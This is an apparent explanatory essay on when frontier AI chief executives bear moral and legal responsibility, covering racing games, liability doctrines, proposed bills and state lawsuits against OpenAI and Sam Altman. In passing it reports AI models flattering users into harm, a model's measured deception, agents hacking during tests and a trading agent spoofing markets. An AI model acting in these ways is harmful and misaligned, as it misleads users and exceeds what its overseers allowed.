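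The table becomes a game of that kind if the payoff for racing against a rival that paces is lowered to 2, because a disaster would hurt the winner too. Pacing is then the best reply to pacing. Let *p* be the chance that B paces. Pacing gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should pace if *p* is above one half. In the original table, pacing is not the better choice for A at any value of *p*.

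Leaders who warn of catastrophe should therefore think they are in something closer to the second game. They can't easily maintain both that winning the race could be disastrous and that it is the best thing that could happen to the company. They can still say they don't trust their rivals, but the remedy for that is to give and seek assurance.

### What one company can still do

Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." That is a more accurate defense than "we can't slow down", since Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed models in 2026 and remained among the leaders.

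Disclosure demands even less of a company. It can publish who has the authority to stop a launch, or how long it spends on testing, without slowing its training. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that one laboratory could do this without anyone else's agreement. Disclosure also gives rivals better evidence about whether the company is pacing, which matters a great deal in the Trust version of the game.

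A conditional commitment can work even in the original table. Suppose A binds itself to pace if B does and to race if B races. B then gets 3 by pacing and 1 by racing, so it paces. But A could then get 4 by cheating. If B would discover the cheating with probability *q* and go back to racing, cheating is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, on average, while keeping the promise is worth 3. A should therefore keep its promise if the chance of discovery is above one third. Outside evaluators matter to any agreement about pace because they can raise that chance.

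In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is partly fair, since the offer didn't require Anthropic to do anything at the time. It would have been a stronger commitment if the company had specified the rivals, the evidence it would accept and a start date.

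Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on precise terms. In the United States, courts can find an agreement between competitors to limit output illegal without examining their reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal pact is much riskier, and the features that would make it effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence that it exists. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

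On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI development that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely on the executives' own statements and press reports and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The claims are unproven, and praising a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to hold back a product.

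Current and former antitrust officials think companies have more freedom to act on safety than they admit. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited the labs to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing information about threats, which is usually acceptable, from agreeing on release dates or the pace of development, which may not be. Antitrust law therefore gives a company a good reason not to sign a pact with competitors, but little excuse for cutting short its own tests.

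A binding rule avoids the problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. In the original table, a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 2, racing is worth 2 against a rival that paces and −1 against one that races, compared with 3 and 0 for pacing. A company also gives up much less by supporting such a rule than by slowing down alone, since the rule would bind its rivals too. A chief executive who lobbies against such a rule therefore loses most of the excuse that competition forces the company to race.

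Amodei has called for legislation that would include outside evaluators and limits on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. In a passage that thezvi quotes with approval, he says companies should remain liable for carelessness even when they comply with the law. But an incumbent that asks for regulation may be protecting its position. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that burdensome rules would crush new companies. The proposal's content is a better basis for judging it than the motive behind it. Duties that apply only to companies training the largest models would be hard to describe as a barrier to start-ups.

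A chief executive also cannot make a government pass a law. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Donald Trump about the calls for restraint, he accepted that there could be guardrails but said that "whoever wins AI wins".

### "If I don't, someone worse will"

Some leaders defend building dangerous technology by arguing that less careful people would otherwise build it. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that the industry as a whole could pose less risk with Anthropic than without it.

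In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons and reasons that someone else will take it if he doesn't. Glover thinks arguments of this kind can sometimes succeed, but only after counting the side effects, including the effect on what other people do. For an AI company, these side effects are large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic, that its research and example reduce this by two percentage points, and that the extra competition adds three. The risk is then 11%, and the argument fails even though Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. If the competition adds only one point, the risk is 9% and the argument succeeds.

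Glover was less forgiving of people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, yet every villager goes hungry again. A company that adds an imperceptible amount to everyone's risk is in the bandits' position if enough others do the same.

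Derek Parfit argued from cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If American and Chinese developers would all have to slow down to prevent a disaster, the American ones can't excuse themselves by citing what the Chinese ones do, because they belong to the same group. A small company is outside the group if its conduct would make no difference even if the others slowed down.

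Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees reach a similar result by asking whether a person could have avoided being a cause. Their test, from *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), can be applied to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking too much. Suppose five boats fish a lake, the stock collapses if three or more overfish, and all five do. No captain could have prevented the collapse alone. But each helped to cause it, since each was a necessary member of some group of three whose overfishing was enough to cause it, and each could have avoided being a cause by staying within the limit. All five are therefore responsible, provided that it was reasonable to expect them to hold back, which it may not have been for a captain whose family would have starved.

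Neither principle fully answers a leader who says that someone *worse* would take their place, because the leader is claiming to reduce the harm. But the claim justifies only conduct that is better than the replacement's. It might justify running an AI company, but not cutting the tests to a week because a rival did. Each time a chief executive matches a less careful competitor, there is less reason to think it matters which of them has the job.

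### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Employees face the same question on a smaller scale. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had already left. Evan Hubinger, who leads research testing Anthropic's alignment methods, stayed, although he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

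Employees who leave take away skills that the companies need and are competing to hire. A company can replace a single engineer fairly easily, but not a whole team. If Amodei is right that a few recruits can change a rival's practices by explaining why they turned it down, a few departures should also have some effect, at least when the people leaving give their reasons publicly.

But the staff most likely to answer such a call are the ones who write the warnings and insist on the tests. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because people inside the company had measured its deception and said the model wasn't good enough. If they had all resigned in the spring, their replacements might have approved it. Staying is easier to defend for someone who can point to a decision they changed than for someone whose presence mainly reassures the public.

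Both choices put the chief executive on notice. A leader whose own researchers say publicly that there is no adequate plan can't claim ignorance and blame it on competitors.

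## When does the law reach a chief executive personally?

A chief executive can owe the public an explanation without being legally required to pay anyone. A court can make them pay, or send them to prison, only if a legal rule applies to them as well as to the company.

In law, a company is a person separate from the people who own and run it. If a chatbot company owes an injured user $5 million, she normally can't collect it from the shareholders, who can lose only what their shares are worth. Courts sometimes make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, when owners have treated a company as a front, for instance by mixing its money with their own. This exception is unlikely to help anyone suing a frontier AI company with its own board and billions of dollars in assets.

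A company's separate legal personality does not protect its officers from liability for wrongs they commit themselves. An employee who carelessly runs over a pedestrian while driving a van for work is personally liable, even though the employer is usually liable too. The same rule applies to a chief executive, but it is harder to identify what the chief executive personally did.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers individuals as well as companies, so a chief executive who developed or used the system cannot make that argument either. It creates no new claim, and defendants can still argue that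 the harm was unforeseeable.

### Taking part in a tort

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or fraud, for which the injured person can claim damages. Under American law, officers are generally liable for a company's tort if they took part in it, ordered it or approved it. They must also have had the mental state the tort requires, so carelessness is enough for negligence but not for fraud.

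A leading California case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), in which the state's Supreme Court held that a condominium resident could sue the directors of her owners' association individually. She had put up extra outdoor lighting after a burglary, and the board ordered her to disconnect it. Because of the wiring, this also turned off her other outside lights, and an intruder attacked her while they were off. A director can be liable for authorising or taking part in the harmful conduct, or for carelessly failing to deal with a hazard under their control that they knew about or could reasonably have known about. The plaintiff must also show that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently. The court was deciding only whether the claim could proceed, so it did not rule on whether the directors had been negligent.

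The woman in the heart-medication case could plausibly meet this test, because the chief executive read the warning about flattery and approved the launch anyway. But without a leaked copy of the warning, her claim might be dismissed early. She has to allege what the chief executive personally did, and she usually can't demand the company's internal documents until a court has let the claim go ahead.

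She would probably also have to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor cited in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), doubts that judges who consider AI valuable to society would hold its developers strictly liable under existing law. Even where strict liability for defective products applies, it generally falls on the business that made or sold the product, not its officers.

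English law gives directors more protection when the company's liability is strict. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a clothing company had infringed a rival's trade marks, and the company's honesty was no defence. The UK Supreme Court held that its two directors could be liable as accessories only if they knew the essential facts that made the company's conduct wrongful. There was no finding that they did, so they were not liable.

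### Misleading the public

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), it sued two men whose companies sold holiday vouchers by telephone without properly explaining what else customers would have to pay. A federal appeals court upheld the order against them personally, using a test that other courts have followed.

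Under that test, an individual can face an injunction (a court order to stop or change a practice) if they took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. To make them repay customers, the FTC must also prove that the individual knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. It doesn't have to prove intent to defraud.

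A chief executive will rarely be able to deny having authority, since the court treated being a corporate officer as evidence of it. Knowledge is harder to prove, and it has to be knowledge of a *deception*. An internal warning that a chatbot flatters people therefore matters most if the company has been advertising the chatbot's advice as reliable.

Repayment has also become harder to obtain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had usually used to seek repayment did not authorise it. The FTC now generally has to either show that the defendant broke a specific rule or go through a longer administrative process.

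An order about future conduct can still be a serious sanction. In 2022 the FTC alleged that Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had failed to fix known security problems before a breach exposed about 2.5 million customers' data. The settlement required Rellas to set up a security programme at certain companies he might later run. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming him, partly because chief executives have to decide how to divide their attention among many risks. A similar order could require the head of an AI company to test for sycophancy at their next company.

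Florida and Texas have their own consumer laws, which treat individuals somewhat differently. Florida courts have asked whether the person directly participated in the improper dealings. But Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of the FTC Act, so the state can argue for a test based on authority to control. Florida can seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation can be "wilful" if the person should have known that the conduct was deceptive.

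Texas courts focus more on who made the false statement. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Supreme Court of Texas held that a home builder's salesman could be personally liable for misstatements about building plots, even though he was acting for the builder. For many of the practices the Texas statute lists, a plaintiff need not show that the speaker knew the statement was false. A chief executive who personally promised that a chatbot was safe could therefore be more exposed to liability in Texas than one who left the promises to the marketing department, even if the second knew more about the chatbot's faults.

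Neither statute would do much for the woman with the heart condition, because both largely exclude claims for bodily injury. They are better suited to stopping a misleading campaign or recovering what customers paid.

### The responsible corporate officer

Criminal liability normally requires much more than holding a senior job. Just Security explains that a person is liable for helping with someone else's crime only if they participate consciously and culpably, and that knowing about the crime is not enough. The federal hacking statute generally requires someone to have *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its AI agents were doing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) concludes that existing law may offer no clear answer.

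Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes an AI trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing, or placing fake orders to move a price, is legal, and starts doing it on a large scale. A person who did this knowingly could get up to ten years in prison. But the people behind the agent may only have been negligent in failing to notice its mistake, and negligence isn't enough for a conviction under the spoofing statute.

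The *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, which comes from American food and drug law, is an exception to the usual requirement. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were adulterated or misbranded, and a jury convicted him although it could not agree on a verdict against the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The statute required no awareness of wrongdoing, and the majority held that anyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction could be guilty.

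The majority reasoned that Congress had chosen to put the burden on people who could at least find out about the danger, whether or not they actually knew of it, because the public was helpless. Justice Murphy objected in dissent that there was no proof of personal guilt. He thought Congress would have to say clearly if it wanted to punish people for an act they had neither joined in nor known about.

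*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, chief executive of a much larger organisation, the supermarket chain Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about them, and a later inspection found that the problem persisted. Park said he had checked with his legal department, the manager in charge was dealing with the problem, and he could have done nothing more constructive. He also admitted that an earlier problem at a Philadelphia warehouse suggested his system for delegating sanitation was not working perfectly.

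The jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. An officer can defend themselves by showing they were powerless to do either. Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed that a jury could convict an officer for carelessness but thought the judge's instructions had allowed this jury to convict Park merely for holding his job.

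Penalties can now be much heavier than $250. After a 2010 salmonella outbreak with about 2,000 reported illnesses, Austin DeCoster, who owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They argued that prison was unconstitutional because they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but a divided appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

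The doctrine would suit frontier AI companies well in some respects. If a similar statute had covered the security of AI tests, prosecutors could have charged an executive with authority over OpenAI's tests without proving that the executive had heard about the agents' activity in May. But prosecutors need a statute that creates a suitable offence, usually one protecting public health or safety. The Clean Water Act, for instance, expressly names responsible corporate officers among the people who can commit its crimes. Hardly any AI legislation does anything similar. An AI product that counts as a medical device already falls under food and drug law, but a general chatbot that answers a question about heart medication may not.

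Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a new offence for companies. It also discusses an alternative under which courts would treat an AI system's conduct as that of the firm that controls and benefits from it. One objection is that the firm's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. The same objection applies to punishing a chief executive for everything an agent does. *Park* only partly resolves it, by excusing officers who could not have prevented the violation.

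### Failing to oversee the company

Chief executives also owe duties to the company itself. In Delaware, where OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are incorporated, these include a duty of oversight. Caremark International, a health-care company, paid about $250 million to resolve claims over payments to doctors, and its shareholders blamed the directors for not preventing the payments. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. He also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

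Plaintiffs can now prove it by showing either that the directors made no effort to set up a reporting system or that they had one but consciously ignored its reports. In both cases, even serious carelessness is not enough, because the directors must have acted in bad faith, knowing that they were not doing their job.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how such a claim can get past its first stage. Three people died after a listeria outbreak in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, and that managers had received worrying reports that were never passed on to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue, noting that food safety was "mission critical" to the company. Model safety is plausibly just as central to a company that sells little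 except access to its models. But OpenAI's board-level safety committee would make it difficult to claim that the company had no oversight system at all, so a plaintiff would do better to look for warnings that the company's leaders received and did not act on.

Until 2023 it was unclear whether this duty covered officers who were not directors. That year, in a case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that it did. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court explained that most officers have to watch over their own departments, whereas a chief executive's duty is likely to cover the whole company. To be liable, an officer must also have acted in bad faith.

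Only the company, or shareholders acting on its behalf, can sue over a breach of the duty of oversight, and any damages go to the company rather than to users. In 2021 Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement of an oversight claim about the 737 Max, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families. A chief executive who owned 5% of a company's shares and paid it $100 million in damages would get about $5 million back through the value of those shares.

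OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, but Delaware law gives those people no right to sue over how directors do this. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares company law in several common-law countries, finds that the duty to act in a company's best interests is rarely enforced and does very little to help staff displaced by AI.

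A regulator can enforce directors' duties more easily than shareholders can. Australia's securities regulator, for example, can take directors to court for lack of care. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that Australian directors ought to know about the risk of staff using AI agents without approval, even if no one has told them. That standard is much closer to ordinary negligence than Delaware's requirement of bad faith is. But a penalty paid to the state would not compensate an injured user either.

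### Why chief executives seldom pay

Several other rules protect executives from paying, including the *business judgment rule*, under which courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in what they honestly believed were the company's interests. Unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption, a court won't ask whether the decision was wise. A chief executive who compared the cost of delaying a launch with the risks and chose badly would probably get similar deference if shareholders sued. The rule doesn't protect a conscious decision to break the law, and it isn't a general defense to a negligence claim by an injured stranger.

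*Exculpation* goes further by removing liability for damages in advance. A Delaware company's charter can bar shareholders from claiming damages from directors for carelessness. Since 2022 it can also protect senior officers, including chief executives, but not against claims that belong to the company. Directors and officers remain liable for disloyalty, bad faith and improper personal gains. The charter does not bind users who were never shareholders.

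Shareholders may also struggle to bring a claim. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's listing value of about $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake would cost around $53 billion.

If an outsider wins, the company can often pay on the officer's behalf through *indemnity*. Delaware law lets it cover an officer's legal fees, settlements, damages and fines if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were not harming the company. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. When the company itself is the claimant, it can normally cover only legal fees, because otherwise it would be paying damages to itself.

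Insurance covers much of the rest, because Delaware companies may buy it even for losses they could not indemnify. Policies for directors and officers usually exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it. They also tend to exclude bodily injury, so a claim about the heart medication would more likely fall under the company's general liability policy. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available in the standard forms that many American insurers use for general liability policies.

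In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. Outside directors are part-time board members and are less exposed than a chief executive, but indemnity and insurance protect both. However, nobody can serve a prison sentence or a ban from running a company on the executive's behalf.

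### Laws that name the person in charge

Some laws name the responsible person in advance, which avoids the difficulty of finding them later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must also take responsibility for the internal controls meant to give them accurate information. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the legal requirements can be imprisoned for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the violation is wilful.

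A chief executive's signature on a false certification doesn't prove that the executive knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial for false certification, after a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, and several testified against him, but the jury acquitted him in 2005.

Another part of the act comes close to the beneficiary-pays principle. If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive may have to return bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if the misconduct was someone else's. Maynard Jenkins, who ran the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in a 2011 settlement, although the government did not accuse him of any part in the fraud. His position was much like that of the hypothetical chief executive who innocently sold shares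 before news of an AI harm came out, but the rule applies only to false accounts.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, covers a wider range of failures. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The bank is not allowed to pay a fine that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on one of its managers.

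In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that quickly ran into serious trouble. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the main supplier was ready before the launch. An AI company could likewise name one person as responsible for pre-release testing and another for security. Naming individuals does not always make the chief executive responsible, but it makes it much harder for everyone to say that the decision belonged to someone else.

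### What current AI laws do

None of the main AI safety laws does anything similar. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act penalize large developers, but neither makes an officer personally liable for the company's breach. Under SB 53, developers that break their own safety framework or fail to report a serious incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, which as amended closely follows SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

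The EU's AI Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person", so an individual can be one, but only by developing a model or putting it on the market in their own name. A company that provides a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but its chief executive would not owe the fine.

EU lawmakers have placed duties on managers in other areas. Under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, management bodies must approve and oversee security measures, and can be liable for failures. As a last resort, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from managing an essential business, such as a large cloud provider. The directive doesn't list AI developers as such, so it applies to them only if they also run a service it covers.

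### Two proposals to imprison people

After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress proposed much tougher rules. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the federal hacking statute to the people and companies behind AI agents.

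According to MeriTalk, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. Recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, so it matters a great deal whether the bill applies the term to the operator's conduct or the agent's. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop developers or operators.

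The standard for developers seems to have become stricter while Hawley was preparing the bill. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his earlier outline, under which prosecutors could charge companies that *knew* their agents were capable of crimes. The bill's "had reason to know" standard is close to negligence, which is unusually low for a serious crime. Frontier developers measure their models' hacking ability before release, so they would find it hard to plead ignorance under either version, and most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

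Murphy, a sponsor of the bill, said it would make "the heads of big AI companies" develop responsibly or face prison. Its effect would depend on who counts as a developer. If only the company does, prosecutors would still need to prove that the chief executive personally took part. If the definition includes officers with authority over safeguards, the offence would resemble the one in *Park*, with an added knowledge requirement. Dickinson Wright noted in November that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

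Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who violate or try to circumvent a ban on superintelligence or a pause on advanced AI development. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The pause would last until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

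The summary specifies no mental state for these offences, although the word "circumvent" suggests deliberate conduct. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a much lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests, and a prosecutor might argue that some current models already meet it. An offence that could put a chief executive in prison for 20 years needs a more exact definition of superintelligence.

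Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight.

Other proposals have less to do with chief executives. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved in April 2026, would impose criminal penalties on *companies* whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

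The AI LEAD Act, a bill to make developers liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, could apply to individuals. The text on Congress.wiki defines a developer as a person, which can mean an individual, who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. An engineer who wrote the code fits this definition more easily than a chief executive who approved the launch, and a founder with shares owns part of the company, not the system. Lawmakers who want to reach the person with the most control would do better to name that person's role in the bill.

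### How the legal routes match the four grounds

Causal control matters in every existing route to personal liability, while the importance of knowledge varies. An executive's benefit affects the size or type of sanction more often than it affects whether they are liable. Influence on the industry has almost no legal effect on its own.

| Route | Causal control | Epistemic access | Benefit | Influence on norms |
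|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in a tort | Needed: took part, approved, or neglected a hazard they controlled | Usually what they knew or should have known; fraud needs more | Not needed; may affect punitive damages | Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care |
| Consumer protection (federal test) | Needed: took part or had authority to control | Needed for repayment, not for an injunction | Not needed | Public claims matter if they mislead customers |
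| Responsible corporate officer | Needed: authority to prevent or correct the violation | Actual knowledge not needed | Not needed | No role |
| Duty of oversight | Needed: responsibility for the area | Needed: conscious neglect of the duty | Not needed; exculpation excludes improper gains | No role |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Needed: signs the report and answers for controls | Needed for a criminal conviction | Some gains repayable without personal fault | No role |
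| UK Senior Managers Regime | Needed: responsible for the area | Judged by what reasonable steps required | Income can affect the fine | Accepted practice can inform what was reasonable |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Developer or operator; position of officers depends on the definition | Developers: knew or had reason to know of hacking ability | Not part of the reported test | Could inform which safeguards are reasonable |

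## What have lawsuits against AI chief executives established so far?

No court is known to have held the chief executive of a frontier AI company personally liable for a characteristic of the company's systems. As of early December 2026, judges in the cases against these executives have mostly decided which court should hear a claim or whether it can go ahead.

When refusing to dismiss a claim, a judge normally assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so these procedural rulings don't prove the allegations. Settlements don't prove them either, since defendants often pay to avoid a trial.

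| Case or inquiry | Executives involved | Latest reported step | What it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI | Altman | Federal judge returned it to state court, September 2026 | Which court hears it |
| Texas v. OpenAI | Altman | Texas filed it in October 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Altman | California court grouped it with similar cases, February 2026 | How the cases proceed |
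| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | Altman | Federal judge let it run alongside a related case, April 2026 | Whether it was a duplicate |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The company's two founders | Settlement, January 2026 | Ended the case without a finding on the merits |
| French inquiry into X and Grok | Musk | Prosecutor asked judges to place him under formal investigation, May 2026 | Nothing about guilt |
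| Musk v. Altman | Altman and Brockman | Judge dismissed Musk's claims as too late, May 2026 | Timing only, in a dispute about OpenAI's charitable mission |

### Florida and Texas

NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, as the first by a state over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings. The state sued Altman and five OpenAI entities. It asks the court to find that they broke consumer law, breached a duty of care and created a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

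In paragraph 28 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman "actively and personally participated" in the unlawful conduct, that he "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" it, and that he "personally and directly benefited". Control and benefit are two of the four grounds for responsibility, and the state alleges knowledge elsewhere. But paragraph 28 doesn't identify a meeting, feature or decision. Benefit is also harder to show than for most founders, because Altman owns no shares in OpenAI.

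The state makes more specific allegations about the GPT-4o launch and about what Altman told the board. It pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", meaning it believes these allegations but does not claim first-hand knowledge of them. It attributes to Altman the public statement that GPT-5 was like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state would have to show that this misled people, and the defence could call it ordinary sales talk.

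OpenAI told NPR that minors need significant protection and that it has built tools to estimate users' ages and help parents monitor them. This defends the product but doesn't address Altman's role. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the defendants could owe billions of dollars in penalties. At $10,000 per violation, even $1 billion would require 100,000 violations, so the total will depend heavily on how the court counts them.

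Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The state won on where the case will be heard, but the allegations about Altman remain untested.

Texas sued on 23 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* reports that the state wants Altman held personally liable for his alleged involvement in misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety. This theory is narrower than Florida's and fits Texas law's focus on who made the statement. Texas also wants an independent evaluator to approve every new model before OpenAI releases it to Texans. If the court agreed, Altman would lose some control over launches, even if he owed no money.

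Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, calls the attempt to hold OpenAI's chief executive personally liable unusual. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. The Texas suit and an earlier suit by another state both attribute OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", in almost identical passages. Texas seems to have borrowed much of its argument from the earlier suit, so its suit is weak evidence that the earlier one is right.

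The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk was helping to fund the campaign and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok. These facts are a good reason to examine why the state chose to sue OpenAI, but they don't make the allegations false.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. The suits are separate but have the same lawyers and share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states object to the sycophancy of some models, among other things, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) also describes OpenAI as the target. It is unconfirmed whether any of the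 eight states also sued Altman.

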